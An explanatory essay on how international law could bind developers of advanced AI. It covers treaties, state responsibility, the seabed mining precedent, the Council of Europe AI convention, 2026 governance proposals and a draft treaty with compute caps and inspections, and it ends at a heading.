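# Can international law bind the developers of advanced AI? Treaties, state responsibility, export controls and licensing

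## How international law reaches a private company

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another, on subjects such as borders, war, trade and the sea. Companies mostly encounter it indirectly, through the laws of the countries where they do business. This matters for advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks with little supervision) because private companies build nearly all of it. A treaty on advanced AI would bind governments, but it would reach developers (the companies or bodies that train the models) only if something else, such as national law, applied its rules to them.

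The question took roughly its present form in July 2024 with *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024), a post for the Institute for Law & AI. Baker asked where states could get "hard" control of the technology. Hard control, unlike voluntary principles, means a legally binding rule that can stop or change what a developer does and carries a consequence for breach. Baker's answer is easier to follow with some legal background.

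### What binds a state

Lawyers usually start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Article 38 lists treaties and custom first among the sources of international law.

A treaty is a written agreement between states. Diplomats negotiate a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and from then on each ratifying state is a state party, bound by its terms. A state that has signed but not ratified has little obligation beyond not defeating the treaty's purpose, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much binding law exists.

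Customary international law consists of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. A customary rule binds states without their signature, unless they objected persistently while it was forming. One such rule, the duty of due diligence, obliges states to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under their jurisdiction from seriously harming other states.

Both depend on the consent of states. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the Singapore legal scholar Chesterman (2021) explains that international law generally leaves a state free to act unless it has agreed to a prohibition, by treaty or through custom. Chesterman regards the resulting weakness as deliberate, because stricter rules would attract fewer states and stronger institutions would attract fewer members.

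Deep-sea mining is a current example of how international law applies to a state that has not consented to a treaty. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty that governs the oceans, and its government is now processing applications to mine the international seabed under an American statute. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues, partly from past American practice, that customary law still requires the United States to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental impact beforehand. But it treats Article 209(2) of the convention, which requires national pollution rules to be at least as effective as the international ones, only as evidence of what diligence requires, not as binding on a state outside the treaty. Custom could probably do about as much for AI, in that it might create a general duty of care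 but would not set a threshold, specify a test or provide an inspector.

Governments have also adopted many texts on AI that developers have no legal duty to follow. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural body, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Figueroa, 2025) describes it as universal in ambition but not legally binding. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI in March 2024. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites the resolution as an example of how awkwardly the UN deals with companies. It "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws", which companies already had to obey. Texts of this kind can still influence later treaties or national statutes.

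### From a treaty to an order

Suppose a treaty requires its parties to stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of training compute (the total number of calculations used in training) without an authority's approval. Four things must happen before that duty on states becomes a legal obligation for a company.

1. The state ratifies, and the treaty enters into force for it. The state now owes a duty to the other parties. A company that starts a forbidden training run the next morning has, in most countries, still broken no law.
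2. The legislature passes a statute that forbids the run without a licence and gives some authority the power to grant or refuse one. Countries differ here. Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, while in the United Kingdom a treaty changes nothing in domestic law until Parliament acts. Even a court that can apply treaties directly will struggle with a clause that tells states to "take measures" and tells companies nothing.
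3. A regulator turns the statute into particular demands. It takes applications, asks for records, sends inspectors and, if need be, orders a company to stop.
4. A penalty stands behind the order: a fine, a lost licence, or prison for the people responsible, with national courts to impose it.

*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg, gives an unusually full judicial account of this process. It sets out what a state owes when a company that it sponsors mines the seabed. The judges reasoned that the law of the sea convention binds only states, while companies' obligations rest on domestic law. The state's "responsibility to ensure" that its companies comply connects the two. The state meets this responsibility by using its power over companies of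 its nationality and under its control. It must pass laws and regulations, back them with administrative measures, and make the company's obligations enforceable. Its statute may need to include penalties. The judges noted that Germany and the Czech Republic already had such laws.

They also concluded that a state cannot discharge its duty merely by signing a contract with the company. Outsiders could not invoke such a contract against the state, and since nobody has to publish it, they might have no way to check that the state had done its part. The same two objections would apply if a government tried to carry out an AI treaty through private agreements with its developers.

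This scheme has a gap, and an AI treaty on the same pattern would have the same gap. The state's duty is one of conduct, so it must make its best efforts but does not guarantee the result. If a company breaks the rules despite laws that were "reasonably appropriate" to prevent this, the state is not liable for the damage. The company may be, but that depends on someone being able to sue it and collect. Treaties can impose stricter liability. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, which Chesterman offers as an interesting model, a state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the Earth's surface from space objects launched from its territory, however careful it was. This gives governments a strong reason to license the companies that launch them.

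### Companies with duties of their own

A few parts of international law do apply directly to people or companies. International criminal law binds individuals, and the International Criminal Court tries them for genocide and war crimes, but it cannot try a company. For companies, the best example is again the seabed, where an international body signs contracts with them.

The Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind, and puts them under the International Seabed Authority, in Jamaica. A company that wants to explore or mine there needs a contract with the Authority. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group (*Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*,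 2026). The contract binds the company itself, and the company can sue the Authority before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg.

The scheme still depends on states. A company cannot apply without the sponsorship of the state whose nationality it has. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too, and either state may refuse. Much of the policing happens under the sponsoring state's domestic law. As ITLOS pointed out in 2011, national courts must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would a judgment of their own highest court.

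A dispute in 2026 tested how firmly this binds a company. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to facilitate deep-sea mining under American law, including in international waters, and the parent company soon announced that it would seek to mine commercially through a US subsidiary. The Authority's council then asked for an inquiry into possible breaches by contractors. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) recounts these events. The two subsidiaries sued to have the inquiry suspended. The NUS Centre for International Law describes their suits as the first contentious cases that private contractors have brought against the Authority.

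On 18 July 2026 the judges ordered the Authority to respect due process but did not suspend the inquiry. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, interprets this outcome as preserving the Authority's supervisory role. Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* that within days the Authority had extended the disputed contract and postponed its mining rules. Meanwhile, the American application went ahead. Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) that the company expected a decision by mid-December.

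So a company can have direct duties under an international contract, and a tribunal to hear its complaints, and still turn to a government that never joined the treaty. The direct duties gave the Authority grounds to investigate, but no power over the US government. For AI, this lack of power over non-members seems the more worrying part of the precedent, since a treaty without the United States or China would leave out countries where much of the leading work happens.

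### Which state may regulate

When a company operates in several countries, more than one government may have a claim to regulate it. International law recognises three main grounds.

Territory is the simplest ground. A state may regulate what anyone does on its soil, including a foreign company's data centre, its local office and its sales to local customers. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, and a company usually has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The third ground, effects, is the most contested. It lets a state regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home, and American courts have used it against foreign cartels since 1945. A state that claims to regulate conduct outside its territory, on the basis of either nationality or effects, is claiming what lawyers call extraterritorial jurisdiction.

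The classic case is the *Lotus*, from 1927. The *Lotus*, a French steamer, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey had no authority over what a Frenchman did on a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, found no rule that forbade the prosecution, since the effects of the officer's conduct had occurred on a Turkish vessel. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

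The second holding matters at least as much for AI. A government may write a rule that applies to a foreign developer, but it cannot send inspectors to that developer's offices abroad unless the other government agrees. A developer that is incorporated in one country, trains its models in a second and sells access in a third can be regulated by all three. Without that agreement, though, each country can enforce its rules only through what is within its own reach, such as the developer's assets, customers or suppliers.

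An AI system might also run with no identifiable owner anywhere, in which case none of these grounds helps much. To prevent this, Chesterman suggested a global "red line" under which the conduct of every AI system should remain traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. Most of the other demands depend on this one, although it is modest.

### Three places where a binding rule could bite

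Baker divided the possible controls according to where in the life of an AI system they apply.

The most natural place to regulate AI is its use. States could agree to ban or restrict particular applications, much as the EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring, and add to the list as new harms appear. Arms control treaties offer a model. This approach is simple, but a list of forbidden uses deals mainly with deliberate misuse. A system may also malfunction or escape its developer's control during a permitted task.

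Controls on development would apply earlier, whatever the model is for, and could take more varied forms. States could require developers to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or to test models before release and hold back any that fail. They could require notice to other governments, or even their approval, before a big training run. Instead of regulating individual models, they could also check whether each state's own oversight meets an agreed standard. Any such scheme needs a threshold that exempts small models, which pose little danger, and the threshold will probably need regular revision as the technology changes. The scheme must also leave some lawful route for safe development above the threshold, or the countries that expect to gain most from AI will not join.

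The last place is industrial inputs. Training takes data, algorithms and computing power, and Baker judged computing power the easiest of these for states to control. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, track and withhold, and very few companies make the advanced ones. An agreement could deny chips to states that break the rules or stay outside them, or steer chips towards some developers and away from others. National export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a licence, are the legal model, and older multilateral export regimes show how allies might coordinate them. Baker thought the agreement would also have to restrict the spread of trained models and chip-making technology, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build nuclear weapons.

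Baker saw two ways a treaty could bind companies. The states that join could promise to pass laws binding them, or the treaty could impose duties on companies directly, which is rarer. Even with direct duties, states would probably still do most of the enforcement.

Because no state has to join, Baker's scheme also involves a trade-off between speed and breadth. A small group that includes the leading AI countries could agree faster, but the harms would reach countries that had no say. As a compromise, Baker suggested starting with a small group, letting other states join later and offering them something in return, such as access to the most advanced systems. There are precedents for both starting small and offering incentives. A 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union included a pledge to work for a global ban, and a worldwide convention followed in 1993.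 The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civil nuclear energy to states that give up nuclear weapons.

In July 2024 nearly all of this was hypothetical. OpenAI, a group of former statesmen and Pope Francis had called for binding rules without detailing what a treaty should control. Baker thought binding international governance was unlikely in the near term, given that year's tensions and because both the United States and China were reluctant to accept legal limits on their sovereignty or national security. A sudden jump in capabilities or a serious AI incident could change that quickly, leaving little time to draft an agreement. States had needed more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of nuclear material to a statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

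### The case against relying on states

Some legal scholars doubt that international law can regulate AI companies through states. Figueroa says it has the "wrong targets" because it puts the burden of enforcement on states, although some technology companies have more resources than the countries where they operate. A company can have its data labelled in one country, test its algorithms in another and sell the product in a dozen more. Domestic law often protects its trade secrets and limits its liability. Figueroa expects enforcement to be mostly aspirational in poorer countries, and concludes that public international law will be only part of the solution.

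Chesterman argued in 2025 that knowledge and power over AI now sit largely with companies. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers counted in 2022. Organisations such as the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, and sometimes vehemently opposed to it. Users have an interest in restraint but no leverage over the companies, which have little interest in restraining themselves.

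The usual reply is that other dangerous industries are also private, and international rules reach them through governments. States, not shipping companies, sign maritime safety conventions. The state whose flag a ship flies must certify it, and a port state can inspect it and refuse to let it sail. Airlines depend on national certificates that follow internationally agreed standards. Nuclear plant operators answer to a national regulator, while international inspectors check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2021 Chesterman relied on the nuclear case in particular, arguing that industry standards and treaties both matter but that only states hold the "regulatory hammer".

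This reply is right about the legal mechanism, but it is less clear how far it applies to AI. Reactors, aircraft and ships are large and countable, while AI, as Chesterman conceded in 2025, is amorphous and hard to contain. Baker's argument about chips partly answers this objection, since chips can at least be counted. The worry about weak states also matters less for some controls than for others. A rule on training needs capable regulators only in the few countries that host the leading developers, whereas a rule on harmful uses needs them nearly everywhere.

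Governments must also be willing to use their power over companies. Between 2020 and 2023 China carried out a purge of its technology companies, during which Alibaba was split into six entities and shares lost trillions of dollars in value. Chesterman doubted that Washington or Brussels would accept such costs. If that is correct, the sceptics are describing governments that are reluctant to use their power, not governments that lack it. A treaty might reduce that reluctance by assuring each government that its rivals' companies face the same limits.

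### Four questions for any instrument

Chesterman warned that even where governments are willing, international law will fail if states cannot agree on the rule, if nobody can attribute the conduct to a state or other actor, or if the consequences of breach are too weak. Detecting a breach is also difficult. These problems suggest four questions to ask of any legal instrument that might control AI developers.

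A rule may bind every state, only the states parties to a treaty, or a named company, and a rule that binds a state may be two or three steps away from the people running the computers. Rules also differ in what they forbid. A duty to publish a safety plan and a ban on training are both binding law, but only the ban stops a training run. States check one another for breaches through what they call verification. This is easier for chips in a data centre than for a change to an algorithm, and it is harder still if inspectors need permission from the government they are checking. A breach may lead to a diplomatic complaint years later, or to an order that takes a product off the market the same day.

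## The Council of Europe's AI convention: a binding treaty with optional rules for companies

States have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2024). It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The organisation's ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but China did not take part.

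A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties, creates a standing forum, and leaves detailed rules to later agreements called protocols. This one is therefore unlikely to cap the size of a training run. It matters to developers because it covers private companies, although each government chooses how to apply it to them.

### What the parties promise

Each state party must take measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from their design to their retirement. The treaty's principles include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. The treaty also provides for remedies if an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights. That person should have enough information to contest the decision and an authority to complain to.

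Most of the articles say that each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" towards some goal. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is good evidence of what the negotiators meant. It says that "maintain" lets a state rely on existing laws, and that the treaty creates no new human rights. The measures may also include non-binding guidance, or industry agreements that support self-regulation. So a government with sound laws on discrimination and data protection could probably join without passing a statute.

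This approach is easier to defend where human rights law already exists and the difficulty lies in applying it to software, as in the report's examples, which include welfare decisions, credit scoring, hiring, policing and border control. It is a poor fit for dangers such as a model escaping its developer's control, because most countries have no existing rule on that to maintain.

### The choice over private companies

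Article 3(1)(a) applies the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A developer that runs a benefits system under a government contract is covered for that work. Article 3(1)(b) covers companies' other AI activities. It obliges each party to "address risks and impacts" from private actors in keeping with the convention's purpose. A party can do this by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or "by taking other appropriate measures", and it must file a declaration of its choice.

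The phrase "other appropriate measures" sets a low minimum. The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that the duty is binding and that merely acknowledging the risks is not enough, but also that the duty "does not necessarily require additional legislation" and that voluntary measures can count. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS was much stricter in 2011, when it required states to legislate. Under the AI convention, a government could in principle meet its duty over private developers through voluntary commitments alone.

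In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova links the treaty's coverage of public authorities and private actors to its origin in the Council of Europe. The organisation's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, lets people bring cases against states but not companies.

By 23 October 2026, only three signatories had filed declarations on private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In a one-sentence declaration, Norway promised to apply the convention's main chapters to private actors. The EU promised to apply them to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, by implementing its AI Act. Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures" but did not name any.

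A developer that sells a model in Brussels faces the AI Act, which regulators can enforce with fines. It would face the Act even without the convention, because the EU adopted the Act before the convention opened for signature. The proposed decision on joining, as EU Monitor reproduces it, provides that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the Act and other EU law. Once the convention is in force, the EU would have to explain itself to the other parties if it repealed the Act without replacing it. This would be a mild restraint, since Article 3 lets a party amend its declaration at any time.

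The developer in Kyiv cannot learn from the declaration what it must do, because Ukraine has named no statute, regulator or deadline. Ukraine has also not ratified the convention, so it is not yet bound by it. It could still pass a strict law, since "other appropriate measures" can include one, and the drafters expected governments that chose this option to do more over time. But the convention would not require such a law. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, has signed without making a declaration and would face the same choice if it ratified.

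### Security, defence and research

The convention exempts much of what a control on advanced AI would need to cover. It does not apply to national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the national security exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activities, so it can cover a private developer working for an intelligence agency. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

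General-purpose models make this boundary hard to draw. According to the same report, a dual-use system stays within the convention so far as its intended uses are unrelated to national security. This can work for a camera system with separate civilian and military versions. But if a company trains a single model and sells it to both hospitals and intelligence agencies, it is unclear which rule governs the training, and no outside body has the power to decide.

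The research exemption goes further. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could train a very dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory without engaging any of the main duties. (Whether a model counts as "made available" once the developer's own staff rely on it is an open question, and an important one if companies use their best models internally for months.)

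This exemption has limits. The convention might still apply to a test that reaches real people or outside computer systems. The drafters also intended that once a system is released, its design and development should comply too. Parties must exchange information, "as appropriate", on risks that have arisen in research. Still, none of this obliges a government to stop a training run. In Baker's scheme, the convention is mainly a control on use that covers little of development and does not cover chips.

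### Risk management and moratoria

Article 16 is the most concrete part of the treaty. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and to apply them repeatedly over a system's life. The measures must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant modification. Testing may involve giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. A government that applied all these requirements to companies would have the basis for a decent safety law.

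The article covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These can include catastrophes, since an accident that killed thousands would affect the right to life. But the article has no threshold of capability or training compute at which the duties become stricter, and the convention creates no international body that could set one.

Article 16(4) mentions a "moratorium or ban", which is rare in technology treaties, but it only requires parties to "assess the need" for one. Each party decides whether a use of AI is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and whether to ban it or take a milder measure. The Council of Europe's explanatory report advises governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to look at mitigation first, and to review any ban so that they can lift it later. The clause also covers only "certain uses" of AI systems, not their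 development.

A government could comply by holding an inquiry and deciding against a ban. At most, the clause gives citizens and other parties a question that the government must answer. Article 22 leaves parties free to give more protection than the treaty requires.

### Reports, meetings and disputes

Article 26 is probably the clause most likely to help against a reluctant developer. It obliges each party to have at least one independent oversight body with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". But this body oversees the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so if a party has chosen voluntary measures for companies, the body will have only those to oversee.

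At the international level, the convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. It meets only when the Council of Europe's Secretary General thinks it necessary, or when the organisation's ministers or a majority of the parties ask. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public bodies and private actors. The conference can respond with recommendations, which are not legally binding.

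The treaty provides for no inspections and sets up no committee of independent experts. An older Council of Europe framework convention, on national minorities, has such a committee, which visits countries and publishes its opinions. Under Article 29 of the AI convention, parties that disagree about what it requires must seek a settlement by negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". No court can hear the dispute unless both parties agree, and the treaty sets no penalty for breach. A party can withdraw with between three and four months' notice.

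### Who has joined

The convention did not enter into force in 2025, although some websites report that it did. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then at least three months must pass. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. Albania signed on 15 June, which brought the Council of Europe's count of signatories to 21.

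On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed the same 21 signatories and still only one ratification, the EU's. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Three of the four remaining ratifications must come from Council of Europe member states, such as the United Kingdom, Norway or Switzerland, because the EU is not a member.

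The United States signed the convention on the first day but has not ratified it. If it did, it could use the only reservation the treaty allows, which is for countries with federal systems. The convention would then apply to the federal government, which would have to encourage the individual states to follow it but could leave them any matters that the constitution reserves to them.

China would find it harder to join. Because it did not help draft the convention, it would need an invitation after entry into force, and every existing party would have to consent. That rule is reasonable for a group of states that share a view of human rights, but it is a serious drawback in a treaty meant to restrain companies in competing powers.

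### Weak first, strict later

Defenders of the framework model would answer that the first treaty is only the start. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine how this argument applies to AI. Under this model, states first accept obligations that leave a good deal open, and protocols then specify them. The alternative is a series of separate treaties, each covering one issue with no follow-up. Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most workable option, on a condition discussed below.

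The ozone treaties are the usual example of success. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and take appropriate measures but did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs (the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans) and halve it by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

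The protocol bound companies through national law. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency gave each producer an allowance based on what it had made in 1986, and a company that exceeded its allowance broke American law. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with states outside it, which put those states at a disadvantage. For chemicals already on the list, the parties could tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote that bound all of them, including those that had voted against. Poorer countries got more time to comply, and later a fund to pay for the change. Every UN member state eventually joined.

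Parts of this would carry over to AI. A few companies made most CFCs, just as a few now train the most capable models, and training compute might serve as the quantity to count. But CFC producers expected to sell substitutes. A developer told to stop training larger models has no obvious substitute to sell, and its government may want the larger model for its own purposes. Villalobos and Maas themselves complain that proposals for new AI institutions rely on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies".

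Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirty months after the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The AI convention has been open for signature for twenty-seven months and has one ratification and no protocol. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Vienna Convention was not yet in force when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They were able to go ahead without it because the United States was pressing for controls and the science had suddenly become alarming.

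### Will it ever harden?

Climate change is a counterexample. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and on the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets, in 1997. The protocol entered into force only in 2005, the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising. Villalobos and Maas warn that an AI framework convention could prove ineffective "like many framework conventions before it". A weak treaty can also do some harm by using up years of diplomats' time and letting governments say they have dealt with the problem.

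Their remedy is a hybrid treaty with a wide scope, but with specific obligations, and the means to implement them, on issues where states already agree. Some hard rules would then exist even if no protocol followed. This design seems right, but the Council of Europe convention does not follow it, since its scope is wide and almost nothing in it is specific. However, states may agree only on the easy issues. A hybrid treaty could be strict about labelling AI-generated images but vague about training, and it would then hardly affect developers of the most capable models.

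According to its preamble, the Council of Europe convention is expected to be supplemented by "further instruments". Every party must accept an ordinary amendment. The drafters intended amendments for minor changes and protocols for major ones. The Council of Europe has used a protocol to add a strict rule to a general treaty before. It opened a convention on biomedicine for signature in April 1997, shortly after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. By January 1998 it had a protocol prohibiting the cloning of human beings. The United Kingdom joined neither the convention nor the protocol, and banned reproductive cloning under its own law instead.

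Both the ozone and the cloning protocols followed a shock that made one specific rule easy to agree on. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global AI governance may likewise become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, a framework convention is mainly useful for giving governments a place to meet and a text to build on when the crisis comes. A forum that includes both the United States and China would serve that purpose better, and the Council of Europe's seems unlikely to include both.

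### New proposals in 2026

In autumn 2026, several governments and scholars looked for something broader. On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake, and wanted testing before deployment and ways to intervene when systems misbehave. The same week, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that creates no binding law itself but calls for binding international oversight of the most advanced models by governments.

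*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology executives' own warnings about AI require urgent international efforts to regulate it. The warnings may already have some legal weight, because a state's duty of due diligence depends partly on what it knew or should have known. A government whose leading companies repeatedly warn of a danger will struggle to claim that it didn't know.

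In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) address the rivalry that Balakrishnan treated as fixed, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A sceptic would reply that restraint is rational only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. Their case therefore depends largely on the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), which contends that development and deployment can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. If they are right on both points, a treaty between the two powers would need good inspection more than heavy penalties. The Council of Europe convention would be a poor model for such a treaty because it relies on each government to report on itself.

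On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 agreements are normally political commitments with no legal force, so the compact would probably need a treaty or national statutes behind it to bind developers.

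Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. There is a case for that order, since a country that regulates alone may lose investment to its neighbours, but it leaves British developers without a dedicated AI statute while diplomats negotiate. Britain signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature and could provide one of the four missing ratifications without waiting for the G20.

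## A draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence

The Council of Europe's convention barely regulates the training of AI models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants a treaty that would stop the largest training runs. Its researchers believe that a superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from that premise in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out a treaty article by article, with a commentary and precedents. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

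The draft treaty exists in two main versions. The November 2025 paper puts the United States and China in charge. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much the same articles but a more conventional international agency, and its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". Scher and colleagues kept the same thresholds in a 2026 conference version, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still describes the November text.

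### Defining what is forbidden

Article I forbids each state party to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence and requires it to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is nearly useless as a legal test on its own, because nobody can apply it until the system exists, and by then it may be too late for a court ruling to matter.

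The draft gets around the problem by having the parties presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits in Article IV without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence, whatever they actually intended. A company's lawyers would therefore argue mostly about how much compute was used in training.

| Training compute | Rule in the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
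| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The limit on post-training, which means further training of a finished model, is stricter because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can try to stop anyone from improving those models much.

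The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also combines a broad definition with specific lists. It covers any toxic chemical except those intended for permitted purposes, so a newly invented nerve agent is illegal from the start, while its schedules name the chemicals that companies must declare. Numerical caps are common in arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set its limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships. The Washington treaty is the closer parallel because the draft's compute cap is also below what developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow.

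The usual objection to a compute cap is that it measures the wrong thing, since a large model of protein structures may be harmless and a small, cleverly trained general model may be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Their draft lets the treaty's agency exempt activities that it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the cap. Compute seems defensible as a legal trigger because a company can check it in advance and a prosecutor can prove it later, but it works much less well as a measure of danger and is getting worse at this every year.

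### One training run, step by step

Suppose a company in Texas wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit. The chips cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. If each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, as the drafters assume, the run takes about 500,000 seconds, or just under six days.

The United States must report the run, because the treaty binds states and not the company. Before training starts, the US government must give the treaty's agency, the Coalition Technical Body, all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The government would need a statute that makes the company hand these over.

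Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be at the data centre in person. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour.

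Suppose the company continues the run after its six days. On the twelfth day the run passes 10^24 FLOP and becomes illegal. The inspectors would probably notice, since Article VII gives them continuous access to the site. The United States again has the duty to stop the run, and it would need a regulator with the power to order a shutdown and courts to enforce that order.

If the United States does nothing, China can raise a formal concern. The United States then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, in which time the run would use another 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The next step is the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council takes its "proactive" decisions by consensus, and the articles on inspections and disputes do not require an accused member to abstain, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself.

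The annotated draft instead sets up a council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which decides most questions by simple majority with no vetoes. Its rules for starting a training run are looser. If the agency does not respond to a report within 30 days or ask for more time, the run counts as approved and can begin without a Chinese inspector's signature.

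Neither arrangement is obviously better. A council that can outvote the United States could enforce the treaty against it, but the United States is less likely to join one. Chesterman described this trade-off in international law generally, where stronger institutions attract fewer members.

Article VII of the draft allows for chips with a built-in switch, so that the council could disable them remotely if it could not verify compliance. This would avoid much of the diplomacy and stop a company without help from any national court, which is very unusual in international law. But secure versions need another two to five years of development, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues rely on. Until then, people would have to monitor the chips, or owners would have to turn them off.

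### Finding the chips

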